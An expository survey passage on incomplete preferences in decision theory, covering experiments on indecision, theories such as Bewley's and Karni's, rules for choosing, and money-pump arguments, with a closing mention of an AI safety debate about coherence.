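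They reach their conclusion by elimination, but difficulty is a third possible cause. In a version with 200 new subjects, some payouts were unknown amounts or arithmetic expressions that contained them, and 76 percent of subjects declined at least once. Hardly any of this increase can come from unsettled attitudes to risk, because someone who cannot work out what a bet pays cannot rank it, even if her tastes are settled. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of ordinary bets with known chances, since comparing them also takes some calculation. The theories of Aumann, Bewley and their successors do not include this kind of indecision.

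There are also doubts about the payment scheme. Nielsen and Rigotti gave subjects few details of how the estimate worked, and they do not claim that answering truthfully was best for every possible subject. Halevy and colleagues add that a subject who most wanted to randomise between two bets could not tell the computer so.

### Do reversals reveal hidden indecision?

Nielsen and Rigotti also looked for indecision that subjects did not report. Sometimes a subject ranked one bet above another when she was free to decline, but picked the other when she had to choose. This happened with 14 percent of strict rankings, and 95 percent of subjects reversed a ranking at least once. If every such reversal is a sign of indecision, 98 percent of subjects had incomplete preferences.

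The best argument for this interpretation is that the pairs many subjects declined to rank were also the pairs on which many others reversed their choices. The correlation across questions was 0.83 for one of the two main bets and 0.80 for the other, so the two kinds of behaviour probably have something in common, such as the difficulty of the comparison.

But errors would produce the same pattern. People make more mistakes when two bets are close in value, and those are also the pairs they are more likely to leave unranked. Even when one bet paid more than the other whatever the word turned out to be, subjects ranked the better bet higher only 89 percent of the time. Independent error rates of about 7.5 percent in each part of the experiment would be enough to reverse 14 percent of rankings.

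The 98 percent figure is even weaker evidence, because it counts anyone who reversed a single ranking. A typical subject gave about 45 strict rankings. If each ranking had a 5 percent chance of being reversed, about 90 percent of subjects would reverse at least one. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they cannot distinguish hidden indecision from other kinds of random choice in their data.

Subjects contradicted transitivity in 4.0 percent of forced choices, but in only 1.7 percent of the strict rankings they gave freely. If forced choices between incomparable bets caused most of the resulting cycles, the cycles should nearly always include a pair that the subject had declined to rank or called equal. Only 29 percent did, compared with 22 percent of the choices that involved no cycle.

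### A test of complete preferences

An experimenter can observe hesitation without asking about it by letting people randomise. Cettolin and Riedl (2019) let subjects choose between a bet with unknown chances and a series of lotteries with known ones, or leave the choice to a random device. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half the subjects chose the device more than once. In a second experiment, half of these repeated randomisers never paid even a small amount to use the device, as expected if they were undecided, and about a third always paid, as expected if they liked randomising. But Halevy and colleagues point out that some complete preferences could also explain the use of the device, so they looked for choices that no reasonable complete preference would allow.

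Their 218 subjects, students at the University of Toronto, saw pairs of shapes and bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Because there was only one prize, attitudes to risk did not matter, so any doubt had to be about beliefs. In each of 12 rounds, a subject compared the bet on the left shape with lotteries that offered the same prize at known chances. She could name a single chance at which she would switch from the bet to the lottery, or a range. If the lottery's chance fell within her range, she got the bet or the lottery with equal probability. She then did the same for the bet on the right shape. Finally, she chose between the two bets or set the odds for a random draw between them.

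Suppose she names a range of 45 to 55 percent for both bets. She cannot then have complete preferences that satisfy a few mild assumptions, as the following steps show:

1. When the known chance is 55 percent, she accepts a coin toss between the lottery and the bet on the left shape. If her preferences are complete, she must find this coin toss at least as good as the lottery. The same is true of the coin toss that involves the bet on the right.
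2. Suppose her preferences are convex, which means that a mixture of two options is at least as good as a third option whenever both of them are. An even mixture of the two coin tosses is then at least as good as the lottery.
3. This mixture gives her the lottery half the time and a randomly chosen bet the other half. Since one of the shapes is larger, a bet chosen by a fair coin wins exactly half the time.
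4. The mixture therefore wins with probability ½ × 0.55 + ½ × 0.5, or 52.5 percent. She would have to find this at least as good as a 55 percent chance of the same prize, which is absurd.

If u_L and u_R are the upper ends of the ranges for the left and right bets, the general condition is

½ × [(u_L + u_R)/2 + ½] ≥ min(u_L, u_R).

Defenders of completeness can appeal to convexity, the usual explanation of why someone with complete preferences would want to randomise. For an undecided person, the argument fails at the first step. She may accept the coin toss because she cannot rank the bet against the lottery, so her accepting it does not imply that she finds it at least as good.

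Halevy and colleagues also test a narrower class of preferences, which includes maxmin and other common theories that use several probability measures. For this class, the two upper ends must add up to no more than 100 percent.

In 53 percent of rounds, subjects behaved like standard expected utility maximisers. In 41 percent they named at least one range, and the ranges were wide, averaging about 27 percentage points. When they named a range, their answers violated the conditions for the narrower class 90 percent of the time and those for convex preferences in general 43 percent of the time. Subjects who had done well on a quiz about the rules violated them nearly as often as the others.

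One comparison separates indecision from indifference particularly well. Subjects picked the larger of two shapes nearly equal in area about as often when the shapes were squares (58 percent) as when they were rectangles (55 percent). For the squares, half named exactly 50 percent for both bets, as an indifferent person would, and 32 percent named a range. For the rectangles, 18 percent named 50 percent for both and 54 percent named a range. Having to weigh height against width seems to have left people undecided about the rectangles rather than indifferent.

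Bewley's theory fits these answers better than the theories with complete preferences, provided that an undecided person randomises. Its inertia assumption does not apply, because neither option was the status quo. The theory implies that the two ranges mirror each other, so someone who names 50 to 70 percent for the left shape must name 30 to 50 percent for the right. The average of the four endpoints is therefore always 50 percent. In rounds with a range, this average was between 49 and 51 percent about half the time. This is modest support, because the average would also be about 50 percent for a subject who marked a band around the middle of both scales. Halevy and colleagues warn that they did not design the experiment to test Bewley's theory.

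The results are harder to reconcile with Karni's model. In 91 percent of the rounds in which subjects named a range, they also chose to randomise between the two bets. Karni's undecided person has no reason to randomise, because once a belief comes to mind, she takes the bet it favours.

### Is most mixing just noisy choice?

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, reaches a less favourable conclusion about incomplete preferences. The paper reports a two-stage online experiment with 900 people, run in July and August 2025. In the first stage, participants saw pairs of lotteries with known probabilities. Two groups used a slider to mix the lotteries in any proportion, and a third chose between the same two lotteries ten times, which also produced a mixture. In the second stage, participants chose in the same way between one of the original lotteries and the mixture they had made from it.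 At either stage, they could skip a question and accept a mixture the computer had set at random.

The second stage is meant to reveal why people mix:

- A person who mixes because she likes the mixture best should now choose the mixture, with little or no weight on the original lottery.
- If she has a preference but chooses with some noise, she should favour the same side as before. Someone who gave the first lottery more than half the weight should again give it more than half, because the mixture contains some of the lottery she likes less.
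- An undecided person should skip both questions.

In the first slider group, subjects skipped about 9 percent of the first-stage questions. About half of the remaining answers put all the weight on one lottery. Of the true mixtures that subjects followed up with a second answer, 76 percent were consistent with noisy choice, 15 percent with a liking for mixtures (some with both) and 20 percent with neither. Adeney concludes that noisy choice is the main reason for mixing and that incompleteness contributes very little.

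The prediction is so broad that 68.5 percent of the answers would have fitted it even if subjects had set their second weights at random, so the 76 percent is weaker support than it looks. The evidence against a liking for mixtures also depends on what subjects knew. When Adeney told the second slider group that their own mixtures would come back, the share that fitted a liking for mixtures rose from 15 to 24 percent, which is more than chance would produce.

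Skipping is also a poor measure of indecision. Adeney notes that people generally prefer to answer a question, and that someone who dislikes unknown chances would rather set her own mixture than accept an undisclosed one, so the skipping rate is probably a lower bound on indecision. Even so, the skips do not follow the pattern the theories predict. By the independence axiom, a person who cannot rank two lotteries cannot rank either of them against a true mixture of the two. But subjects who skipped a first-stage question answered the related second-stage question 76 percent of the time.

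The experiment also classifies Karni's undecided person as a noisy chooser. Suppose she takes the ticket over $36 64 percent of the time. The resulting mixture gives her the ticket with probability 0.64 and the $36 otherwise. Any value of a that ranks the ticket above $36 also ranks it above this mixture, so in the second stage she again takes the ticket 64 percent of the time. Her answers exactly match the prediction for noisy choice, although she is undecided. Adeney's results are therefore evidence against the idea that undecided people avoid choosing, but not against incomplete preferences as Karni describes them.

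### Which theories do the experiments bear on?

Each experiment leaves room for some doubts and excludes others, so it can support only some of the theories.

| Experiment | Possible source of indecision | Theory it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Tastes for sure goods | Ok's utility vectors for sure things |
| Nielsen and Rigotti, known chances | Attitudes to risk | Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok |
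| Nielsen and Rigotti, word of the day | Attitudes to risk and beliefs | Galaabaatar and Karni |
| Cettolin and Riedl | Beliefs | Bewley |
| Halevy and colleagues | Beliefs | Bewley, and Karni's random choice |
| Adeney | Attitudes to risk | Karni's random choice |

Nielsen and Rigotti found that tastes matter more than beliefs as a source of incomplete preferences. Halevy and colleagues found strong signs of indecision about beliefs, but their experiment gave tastes no role, so the two results are compatible. Together they favour the models that allow indecision about both tastes and beliefs.

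The combined models also imply that, if every belief combines with every taste, people with the same tastes but less precise beliefs should leave more pairs unranked. The evidence for this prediction is weaker. Nielsen and Rigotti compared subjects who were unsure of a belief near one half with subjects who knew that the chance was one half. The unsure subjects declined 3 percent of comparisons and the others 2 percent. For beliefs near one third, there was no significant difference. The two groups were also made up of different people, who may have had different tastes.

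None of these experiments tests how beliefs and tastes pair up within one person, which made such a difference to the two committees.

Choices alone cannot reveal that someone is maximising an Aumann utility, because she would choose exactly as a person with complete preferences does. But one of Nielsen and Rigotti's two payment schemes worked much like Aumann's theory. The computer fitted a single utility function to the rankings a subject was willing to give, then used it to choose between two bets she had never compared.

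## When does each theory tell a person what to choose?

A representation theorem describes a person's preferences, which may not single out one option. She still has to choose something, so she also needs a rule, as Nielsen and Rigotti's computer did.

### Taking something undominated

All the theories share the rule that a person should choose an undominated option, one for which the menu contains nothing she strictly prefers. Gerasimou (2015), in *Partially Dominant Choice*, treats this rule as the benchmark for choice with incomplete preferences. A finite menu always has an undominated option if her strict preferences contain no cycle. She can start at any option and keep moving to one she strictly prefers. Because she never returns to an earlier option, she must eventually stop at an undominated one.

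A person may have no undominated option if her strict preferences contain a cycle or the menu is infinite. Faro's tolerant version of Bewley's theory allows cycles, so every option on a menu may be worse than some other. Even without cycles, the same can happen on an infinite menu, such as all the sums of money below $100, where there is always a larger sum. But if the menu is compact and she has a continuous Aumann utility, some option has the highest utility on the menu, and no other option there is strictly preferred to it.

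How far the rule narrows the choice depends on the menu. If the person with the unsettled a can have the ticket or any whole number of dollars from $26 to $49, only the ticket and $49 are undominated. But suppose the menu is the following:

| Option | Expected utility at a = 0.5 | Expected utility at a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A sure $36 | 6 | 36 |
| A 70 percent chance of $60 | 5.42 | 42 |
| An even chance of $100 (the ticket) | 5 | 50 |

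The two values of a rank the options in opposite orders. She cannot compare any two of them, so the rule excludes nothing.

An example from Evren is more extreme. The prizes are the numbers from 0 to 1, and a person is sure of little except that prize 1 is better than prize 0. Her set contains every continuous utility function that assigns 1 to prize 1 and 0 to prize 0 and stays between −2 and 2. Even if she can choose any lottery over these prizes, every lottery with no chance of prize 0 is undominated. There are such lotteries arbitrarily close to every other lottery, because moving the probability of prize 0 to a prize very near it changes the lottery very little. The rule still excludes any lottery with more than an even chance of prize 0, because she prefers getting prize 1 for sure.

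Gerasimou proposes a rule that narrows the choice further. If a person can rank at least two options on the menu, she takes an undominated option that is also better than some other option on it. The worse option has the same effect as one of Karni's mental decoys, except that it is actually on the menu. For example, adding $30 to a menu of the ticket and $36 leads her to take the $36. The rule accounts for the decoy effect that Huber, Payne and Puto reported, and Gerasimou offers it as a description of behaviour. It would make poor advice, because her choice between two options would depend on a third that she will never take.

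### Maximising one utility function

She could instead adopt a single Aumann utility and always maximise it. This settles every choice on a compact menu, apart from ties, and never leads her to a dominated option. If she uses v, the equally weighted average from the section on Aumann, she chooses the ticket from the menu of three.

It is hard to justify v, because an average that gives more weight to low values of a respects her preferences just as well and would have her take the $36. She also can't pick just any function from a set that represents her preferences in the sense of Dubra and colleagues, because that function may give two options the same expected utility when she strictly prefers one of them.

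She may choose the $36 instead of the ticket if she maximizes a different Aumann utility, but she will never choose the 70 percent chance of $60, whichever Aumann utility she maximizes. A simpler case shows why.

### Three options and a coin toss

Suppose a person has two utility functions and three options. The functions give the first option values of 1 and 0, the second 0 and 1, and the third 0.4 and 0.4. The two functions rank every pair of options in opposite ways, so all three are undominated.

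If the first function has a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w, the weighted values of the three options are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, one of them is at least 0.5, so the third option is never the best.

If she can toss a fair coin to choose between the first two options, the toss gives her an expected utility of 0.5 under both functions. She strictly prefers the toss to the third option, which was undominated only because the menu did not include the toss.

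Evren illustrates such a case with Klaus, an academic who has to book a restaurant for a visiting speaker but does not know whether the guest prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in meat, another in vegetarian food, and a third serves both at a lower quality. Klaus cannot rank any two of the three, but choosing at random between the two specialists may be better than booking the third.

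The menu with the ticket works the same way. A coin toss between $36 and the ticket has an expected utility of 5.5 at a = 0.5 and 43 at a = 1, compared with 5.42 and 42 for the 70 percent chance of $60. The coin toss is also better at every value of a in between, so any Aumann utility must be higher for the coin toss than for the 70 percent chance. Since the utility of the coin toss is the average of the utilities of the $36 and the ticket, at least one of those two must also have a higher utility than the 70 percent chance.

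This problem cannot arise under Evren's version of the theory when a menu already contains every mixture of its options. In that version, a person strictly prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every function in a compact set. Evren proves that if the set also contains all averages of its members, an option on such a menu is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility under some function in the set.

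The proof uses the amounts the person would gain or lose, under each function, by switching from her chosen option to another. With two functions, each switch is a point in the plane, with one coordinate for each function. If the chosen option is undominated, no point has two positive coordinates. When the menu contains all mixtures of its options, the points form a convex set, so a straight line through the origin separates them from the region where both coordinates are positive. The slope of this line gives weights for the two functions such that no switch increases their weighted sum.

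In the example, switching from the third option to the first changes the two utilities by 0.6 and −0.4, and switching to the second changes them by −0.4 and 0.6. Each switch lowers one of the utilities. The coin toss between the first two options gives the midpoint of these changes, (0.1, 0.1), so it raises both expected utilities.

With this result, economists can find everything a person might choose from such a menu by maximising each function in the set in turn and collecting the answers. The result extends to games in which players can use mixed strategies and each has a set of utilities of Evren's kind. The equilibria of such a game are exactly those of the ordinary games in which each player has one function from their set.

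If a menu has no mixtures, the method finds only the options that would still be undominated if the person could randomise. Yuval Heller has proposed this as a stricter standard of rational choice, and Klaus could meet it by tossing a coin before he books. The standard is less compelling when a person cannot commit to the result of the toss, because once the coin has landed, she holds one of the first two options and cannot rank either against the third.

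For preferences of the kind Dubra and colleagues study, Evren gives a different method that works on any menu. The person sets a minimum expected utility for each function in the set, then maximises an Aumann utility among the options that meet all the minimums. Every undominated option is the answer for some choice of minimums. If she insists on at least 0.4 under both functions and cannot randomise, she takes the third option. But she must set a minimum for every function, and the set usually contains infinitely many.

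### Keeping the status quo

Under the inertia assumption in Bewley's *Knightian Decision Theory*, a person leaves the status quo only for something she strictly prefers. According to *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* (2000), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, Bewley added the assumption to prevent her from making a series of mutually inconsistent decisions.

Under the inertia assumption, a person keeps the status quo if it is undominated. If it is dominated, the assumption may not determine the choice. Suppose someone values money linearly and thinks the chance of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6. She has $30 and can exchange it for the rain ticket or for $45. She prefers both to the $30 but cannot rank the two, so inertia does not determine which she takes.

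Inertia also has to be combined with the rule about undominated options, because Bewley's test alone would let her exchange her $30 for $44 when $45 is also available. The two rules never conflict on a finite menu. If some option beats the status quo, she can move from that option to better ones until she reaches an undominated one, which by transitivity also beats the status quo.

Inertia does not apply when there is no status quo. Someone who has won a prize and must choose between the rain ticket and $45 starts with neither. An adviser could call one of them the default, but that would make the choice for her.

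### Filling the gaps with caution

Gilboa and colleagues give a person two rankings of acts. The first is Bewley's incomplete preference, and contains the comparisons she could convince other people to accept. The second is complete and describes what she will choose. It has to meet a lower standard, that nobody can convince her it is wrong. Two axioms connect the rankings:

- Consistency: if f is at least as good as g in the first ranking, it is also at least as good in the second.
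- Caution: suppose f gives the same lottery in every state. If g is not at least as good as f in the first ranking, then f is at least as good as g in the second.

The second ranking must also be transitive, continuous and monotone, and satisfy the limited form of independence described earlier for maxmin expected utility. Gilboa and colleagues prove that both rankings then use the same utility function and the same set Π of probability measures. The first ranks one option at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every measure in Π. The second is maxmin expected utility, which ranks each option by its lowest expected utility across Π.

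The rain ticket shows why caution leads to the lowest value. The ticket is worth more than a sure $39 at every chance of rain from 0.4 to 0.6, so by Consistency she finds it at least as good. It is worth less than a sure $41 if the chance is 0.4, so by Caution she finds the $41 at least as good. She therefore switches from the ticket to the sure amount at $40, which is the ticket's value at the lowest chance of rain.

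The axiom is stated only for comparisons with a certain lottery, but it also determines choices between two uncertain acts. In Bewley's theory, she cannot rank the rain ticket against a milder one that pays $75 if it rains and $25 if it does not. The lowest value of the milder ticket is $45, so she takes it.

If she strictly prefers the certain option whenever Caution applies, Gilboa and colleagues need to assume much less about the second ranking. Completeness, transitivity and continuity, along with Consistency, are enough. Her dislike of uncertainty then comes entirely from how she fills the gaps.

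They accept that Caution is a demanding axiom and that many people find it unreasonable to judge an act by its worst case. Without Caution, a person with maxmin preferences that satisfy Consistency may use any closed, convex subset of Π. If she considers only chances from 0.45 to 0.55, she values the ticket at $45. If she satisfies the full independence axiom, she uses a single measure from Π. Consistency alone therefore allows her to switch at any sum from $40 to $60, so the choice of measures is as arbitrary as the choice of an Aumann utility.

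Girlanda (2014), in *From Preferences to Choice*, considers someone who must combine several ways of completing her preferences. Suppose a cautious method values the rain ticket at the lowest possible amount, $40, and another uses a chance of 0.5 and values it at $50. If she only has to respect what the methods agree on, she may use any fixed weights, and equal weights give $45. If she is pessimistic, she considers a range of weights and uses the least favourable. For example, if the weight on the cautious method ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, she values the ticket at $44. She is certain to arrive at maxmin expected utility only if she considers giving the cautious method all the weight.

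### Caution about risk

*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) applies the same idea to lotteries. It starts with an incomplete preference of the kind Dubra and colleagues study, in which more money is always better. A cautious completion ranks all lotteries, respects the original preference and treats every lottery as exactly as good as some sure sum. If the original preference does not rank a lottery at least as high as a sure sum, the completion ranks the sure sum strictly higher.

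They prove that exactly one such completion exists, and that it values each lottery p at

V(p) = inf over u in U of c(p, u),

where c(p, u) is the sure sum that is exactly as good as p according to u. For example, a person may feel that an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth between $3,500 and $4,500 to her. If she is cautious, she will pay at most $3,500 for it.

The formula compares sums of money, not utilities, so rescaling a utility function does not affect it. A sure sum has the same value under every utility function, so caution lowers the value of risky options only. This can explain a pattern that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979. More than half of their 95 subjects chose both a sure 3,000 over an 80 percent chance of 4,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000 over a 25 percent chance of 3,000. These choices violate independence because the second pair is the first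 with every chance of winning cut to a quarter.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce the pattern with two functions, x^0.8 and −e^(−0.0002x):

| Lottery | Value under x^0.8 | Value under −e^(−0.0002x) | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80 percent chance of 4,000 | 3,026 | 2,904 | 2,904 |
| 25 percent chance of 3,000 | 530 | 598 | 530 |
| 20 percent chance of 4,000 | 535 | 583 | 535 |

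The exponential function sets the value of the 80 percent chance, and x^0.8 sets the values of the two smaller ones. Someone whose incomplete preferences satisfy independence can therefore violate it once she completes them.

If the person with the unsettled a is cautious, she always uses a = 0.5 and values the ticket at $25. She therefore takes $26 over the ticket, although nearly all the attitudes to risk that she considers sensible favour the ticket. Someone whose a had always been exactly 0.5 would make the same choices, so an observer could not tell from her choices that she was ever undecided. Under maxmin expected utility, by contrast, an observer can recover the whole set Π from a person's complete ranking by keeping only the comparisons that still hold however both acts are mixed with a third act.

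Gil Riella combined the two kinds of caution for people who doubt both their beliefs and their tastes. Under his theory, a person whose range for the rain ticket runs from $16 to $60 would value it at $16. *Caution and reference effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) later applied caution to trade-offs between goods. Its model implies that people ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, even if they treat gains and losses symmetrically.

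Maxmin can also select an option that is not best under any weighting. Suppose a person has no idea how likely rain is, so Π contains every chance from 0 to 1. She can have a ticket that wins if it rains, one that wins if it does not, or one with a known 40 percent chance of winning. For any single chance of rain, one of the first two tickets wins with a chance of at least 50 percent, so the third is never best. But each of the first two has no chance of winning at one of the extreme beliefs, so maxmin gives both a value of 0 and she takes the third. If she can toss a coin to choose between the first two, she prefers that, because it gives her a 50 percent chance of winning however likely rain is.

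### Drawing at random

In Karni's random-choice model, a function drawn at random from the person's set determines her choice, so the model gives the probability of each choice. The model predicts her behaviour but does not help her decide what to do.

In the example with two utility functions, she never chooses the third option, because she takes the first option if the first function is drawn and the second option if the second function is drawn. She also never takes the 70 percent chance of $60 when both the $36 and the ticket are available. If every a from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely, she takes the ticket 64 percent of the time and the $36 the other 36 percent. Yet she would take the 70 percent chance about 60 percent of the time if the $36 were the only alternative, and about 32 percent of the time if the ticket were. An observer who saw only choices from the full menu might wrongly conclude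 that she strictly prefers one of the other options to it.

A person might still settle hard choices at random. Danan's *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) shows that doing this systematically can lead to a series of decisions that loses money, and that deliberately selecting an option can avoid the loss.

### A portfolio

Karni and Vierø use an investment problem to show how incomplete preferences affect behaviour. A rain claim pays $1 if it rains, and a dry claim pays $1 if it does not. An investor starts with the same number of each and can trade them at a price of q dry claims per rain claim. Her preferences have the product form, with a set of beliefs Π and a set of utilities U.

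For a single chance of rain π and a single utility u, the best portfolio of w₁ rain claims and w₂ dry claims satisfies

πu′(w₁) / ((1 − π)u′(w₂)) = q.

Different pairs of π and u usually give different answers, and every portfolio between the lowest and highest answers is undominated, because moving from it in either direction makes the investor worse off under at least one pair.

Suppose she has 50 claims of each kind and her utilities are x^a. (The values of a stop at 0.75 here, because a risk-neutral investor would usually put everything into one kind of claim.)

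| Chance of rain | Value of a | Rain claims she might choose to hold at q = 1 | Prices at which inertia keeps her at 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | Only 1 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.5 | 40 to 60 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 31 to 69 | 0.67 to 1.50 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 16 to 84 | 0.67 to 1.50 |

Karni and Vierø prove that both ranges can only grow as an investor becomes less decided about her beliefs and tastes. Her holdings become harder to predict, and it takes a larger price change to make her trade.

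The last two rows have the same range of prices because she starts with equal numbers of claims, and so with no risk. Her tastes then don't affect small trades, just as they didn't affect bets with very small stakes. An observer could therefore work out her beliefs from the prices, since a price of q corresponds to a chance of rain of q/(1 + q), so 0.67 and 1.50 correspond to chances of 0.4 and 0.6. If she starts with 60 rain claims and 40 dry ones, her tastes do matter. She keeps her claims at prices from 0.54 to 1.22 if a is 0.5, and from 0.54 to 1.36 if a can be anything from 0.5 to 0.75.

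When the price moves far enough, inertia implies that she will trade but does not determine how much. Suppose a rain claim comes to be worth two dry claims. For the investor in the third row, any portfolio with between 14 and 40 rain claims would be undominated, but she strictly prefers a portfolio to her original one only if she keeps more than about 29. She will therefore sell somewhere between 10 and 21 rain claims.

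Inertia can even make an investor with more precise beliefs less predictable. At this price, the investor in the second row, whose beliefs are more precise, might keep anywhere from 19 to 32 rain claims, a range of 13. The less decided investor's range is about 10, because inertia excludes the larger trades. Karni and Vierø's result on unpredictability concerns all undominated portfolios, without a status quo.

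As with the rain ticket, maxmin preferences lead to different trades than incomplete preferences do once a person already holds something uncertain. With 50 claims of each kind, a maxmin investor also refuses to trade at prices from 0.67 to 1.50. If she instead has 60 rain claims and 40 dry ones, with a = 0.5 and the same beliefs, she judges her portfolio by the lowest chance of rain. At a price of 1, she therefore sells rain claims until she has 50 of each. Karni and Vierø cite James Dow and Sérgio Werlang's 1992 summary of the difference, which is that people with incomplete preferences tend not to trade, while those with maxmin preferences tend not to hold a position.

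### The theories side by side

The table lists what each theory starts from, what one can recover from its representation or from the choices it predicts, and what a person must add before she can choose.

| Theory | Starts from | Representing set | What one can recover | Rule for choosing | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann | Weak preference over lotteries | One utility function | Some undominated options, but not the preference | Maximise the function | A reason to use this function and not another |
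| Dubra and colleagues | Weak preference over lotteries | A set of utilities | The whole preference | Take any undominated option | A way to choose if several remain |
| Evren | Preference over lotteries whose strict part survives small changes | A compact set of Aumann utilities | The whole preference, and all undominated options on menus with every mixture | Maximise any function in the set | A choice of function |
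| Bewley | Preference over acts, complete for lotteries | A set of probability measures and one utility | The whole preference and the set of measures | Leave the status quo only for something strictly preferred | A status quo and inertia |
| Ok and colleagues, single-prior model | Weak preference over acts, with reduction | One probability measure and a set of utilities | The whole preference and the measure | Take any undominated option | A way to choose if several remain |
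| Galaabaatar and Karni | Strict preference over acts | A set of belief and utility pairs | The whole strict preference | Take any undominated option | A way to choose if several remain |
| Karni | Incomplete preference and random choices | A set of utilities, or of pairs, with weights | The weights, given enough choices and a known set of functions | Follow the function that comes up | Weights that the preference does not supply |
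| Gilboa and colleagues | An incomplete and a complete ranking of acts | A set of probability measures and one utility | The set of measures, even from the complete ranking | Maximise the lowest expected utility | Consistency and Caution |
| Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues | Incomplete preference over lotteries | A set of utilities | Sometimes only part of the set, if one sees only the completed ranking | Maximise the lowest equivalent sure sum | A cautious completion |

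## Can a series of choices leave a person with incomplete preferences worse off?

Suppose the person with the unsettled a has the ticket, which gives her an even chance of $100. Someone offers her $40 for it, and she accepts. He then offers to swap the $40 for another ticket, which gives an even chance of $95. The first ticket is worth between $25 and $50 to her and the second between $23.75 and $47.50, so she cannot rank $40 against either. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but making both leaves her with a worse ticket than the one she started with.

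Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces this one to Ruth Chang. Some argue from it that a rational person's preferences should be complete, because she would not accept a loss that she could see coming.

Indifference carries no such risk. Someone whose a is exactly 1 might swap the $100 ticket for $50, but she would then refuse the $95 ticket, which is worth $47.50 to her. A single choice does not show whether a person is indifferent between two options or unable to rank them. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, tells the two attitudes apart by looking at a series of trades, which may leave her with something worse if she cannot rank the options but never does if she finds them equally good.

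### Which rules allow the loss?

Whether she makes both swaps depends on how she chooses when she has no preference. If her only rule is never to choose an option when she prefers another available one, she may make both, because at each step she prefers neither option to the other. If she follows inertia, she gives up what she has only for something she strictly prefers, so she refuses the first swap because she does not strictly prefer $40 to the ticket. Since strict preference is transitive, inertia can never leave her with something worse than she had at the start.

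A person who always maximises the same Aumann utility swaps the $100 ticket for $40 only if that utility ranks the $40 higher. The utility must also rank the $100 ticket above the $95 one, so she then refuses to swap the $40 for the $95 ticket. A cautious person, who values both tickets as if a were 0.5, takes the $40 and keeps it for the same reason.

In Karni's random-choice model, the result depends on whether a is redrawn for each decision. Suppose every value of a from 0.5 to 1 is equally likely. She gives up the $100 ticket for $40 if a is below about 0.756, which happens 51 percent of the time. She gives up the $40 for the $95 ticket if a is above about 0.801, which happens 40 percent of the time. If a is drawn independently for each decision, she ends up with the worse ticket about 20 percent of the time. If the same value applies to both decisions, she never does, because no value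 is both below 0.756 and above 0.801.

Looking ahead helps her little if she cannot control the second draw. Suppose she knows that the second offer is coming and that she will accept it 40 percent of the time. The first swap then gives her a gamble between $40 and the $95 ticket, which she likes slightly less than $40 for certain if she is in a cautious mood. She now makes the first swap only if a is below about 0.730, and her chance of ending up with the worse ticket falls only to about 18 percent.

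### Two bets that inertia turns down

Inertia can also leave a person worse off. The person in the earlier example values money linearly and puts the chance of rain between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, for $45, and then one that pays $100 if it does not rain, also for $45. Each ticket is worth between $40 and $60 to her, so she does not strictly prefer either purchase to keeping her money, and with inertia she refuses both. Together the tickets cost $90 and pay $100 whatever the weather, so she has passed up a sure gain of $10.

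Nobody who values money linearly and has a single probability for rain would refuse both tickets, because either rain or no rain must have a probability of at least one half, and the ticket for that outcome is worth at least $50. If she instead draws a new probability for rain at random from 0.4 to 0.6 for each decision, she refuses both about 6 percent of the time. Complete preferences alone don't prevent the mistake, since a person with maxmin expected utility has them but values each ticket at $40, so she also refuses both if she considers them one at a time.

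The obvious remedy is to judge the bets together. If the seller offers every combination at once, inertia correctly leads her to buy both tickets, because a certain gain of $10 is better than the status quo and neither ticket alone is.

If the offers come one after the other, knowing about both may not help. Once she has bought the rain ticket, it is part of her status quo, and she has to decide whether to add the second ticket for $45. If the chance of rain is 0.6, the second ticket is worth only $40, so she does not strictly prefer to add it. She can foresee that she would be left with the rain ticket alone, and so she refuses that too. To collect the $10, she must either bind herself to the whole plan or keep comparing her options with what she had at the outset. (The maxmin person needs to do neither. Once she has the rain ticket, adding the second raises her lowest expected gain from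 −$5 to $10.)

Unsettled tastes lead to the same problem if we reverse the two swaps. Suppose a person starts with the $95 ticket and can swap it for $40, then swap the $40 for the $100 ticket. If she follows inertia, she keeps the $95 ticket, although the two swaps would have given her the better $100 ticket.

### Intransitive choices without loss

Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argues that people who keep what they have when they cannot rank the alternatives can make intransitive choices and still be rational. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, presents a dilemma for anyone who wants preferences to be both complete and transitive. If preferences are a person's judgements about her own welfare, she may have no judgement about some pairs of options. If preferences are whatever her choices reveal, they are complete by definition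 but can be intransitive. Either way, she can avoid ending up worse off by keeping what she has until someone offers her something clearly better.

The person who refuses to swap $35 for the ticket, and the next day refuses to swap the ticket for $36, makes intransitive choices of this kind. Nobody can profit from these choices, because neither involves a trade.

Inertia therefore prevents the loss but produces intransitive choices, although *Knightian uncertainty and expected utility theory* describes it as a way to prevent intransitivity. Bewley was not troubled by such choices, because a person who cannot rank two options is not pursuing a goal when she picks one of them.

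Mandler also interprets some well-known findings in behavioural economics, such as the gap between buying and selling prices, as consequences of rational choice rather than departures from it. On his account, a single set of judgements can explain everything a person chooses over time, whereas he accuses behavioural economists of positing a new preference for every decision.

### Taking past choices into account

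A person can also avoid the loss by remembering what she has turned down and never choosing anything strictly worse. Thornley proposes this policy in response to a common claim in AI safety that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse than others it could have followed. Under this policy, a person who has given up the $100 ticket for $40 must refuse the $95 ticket, which she can do without acting against any preference.

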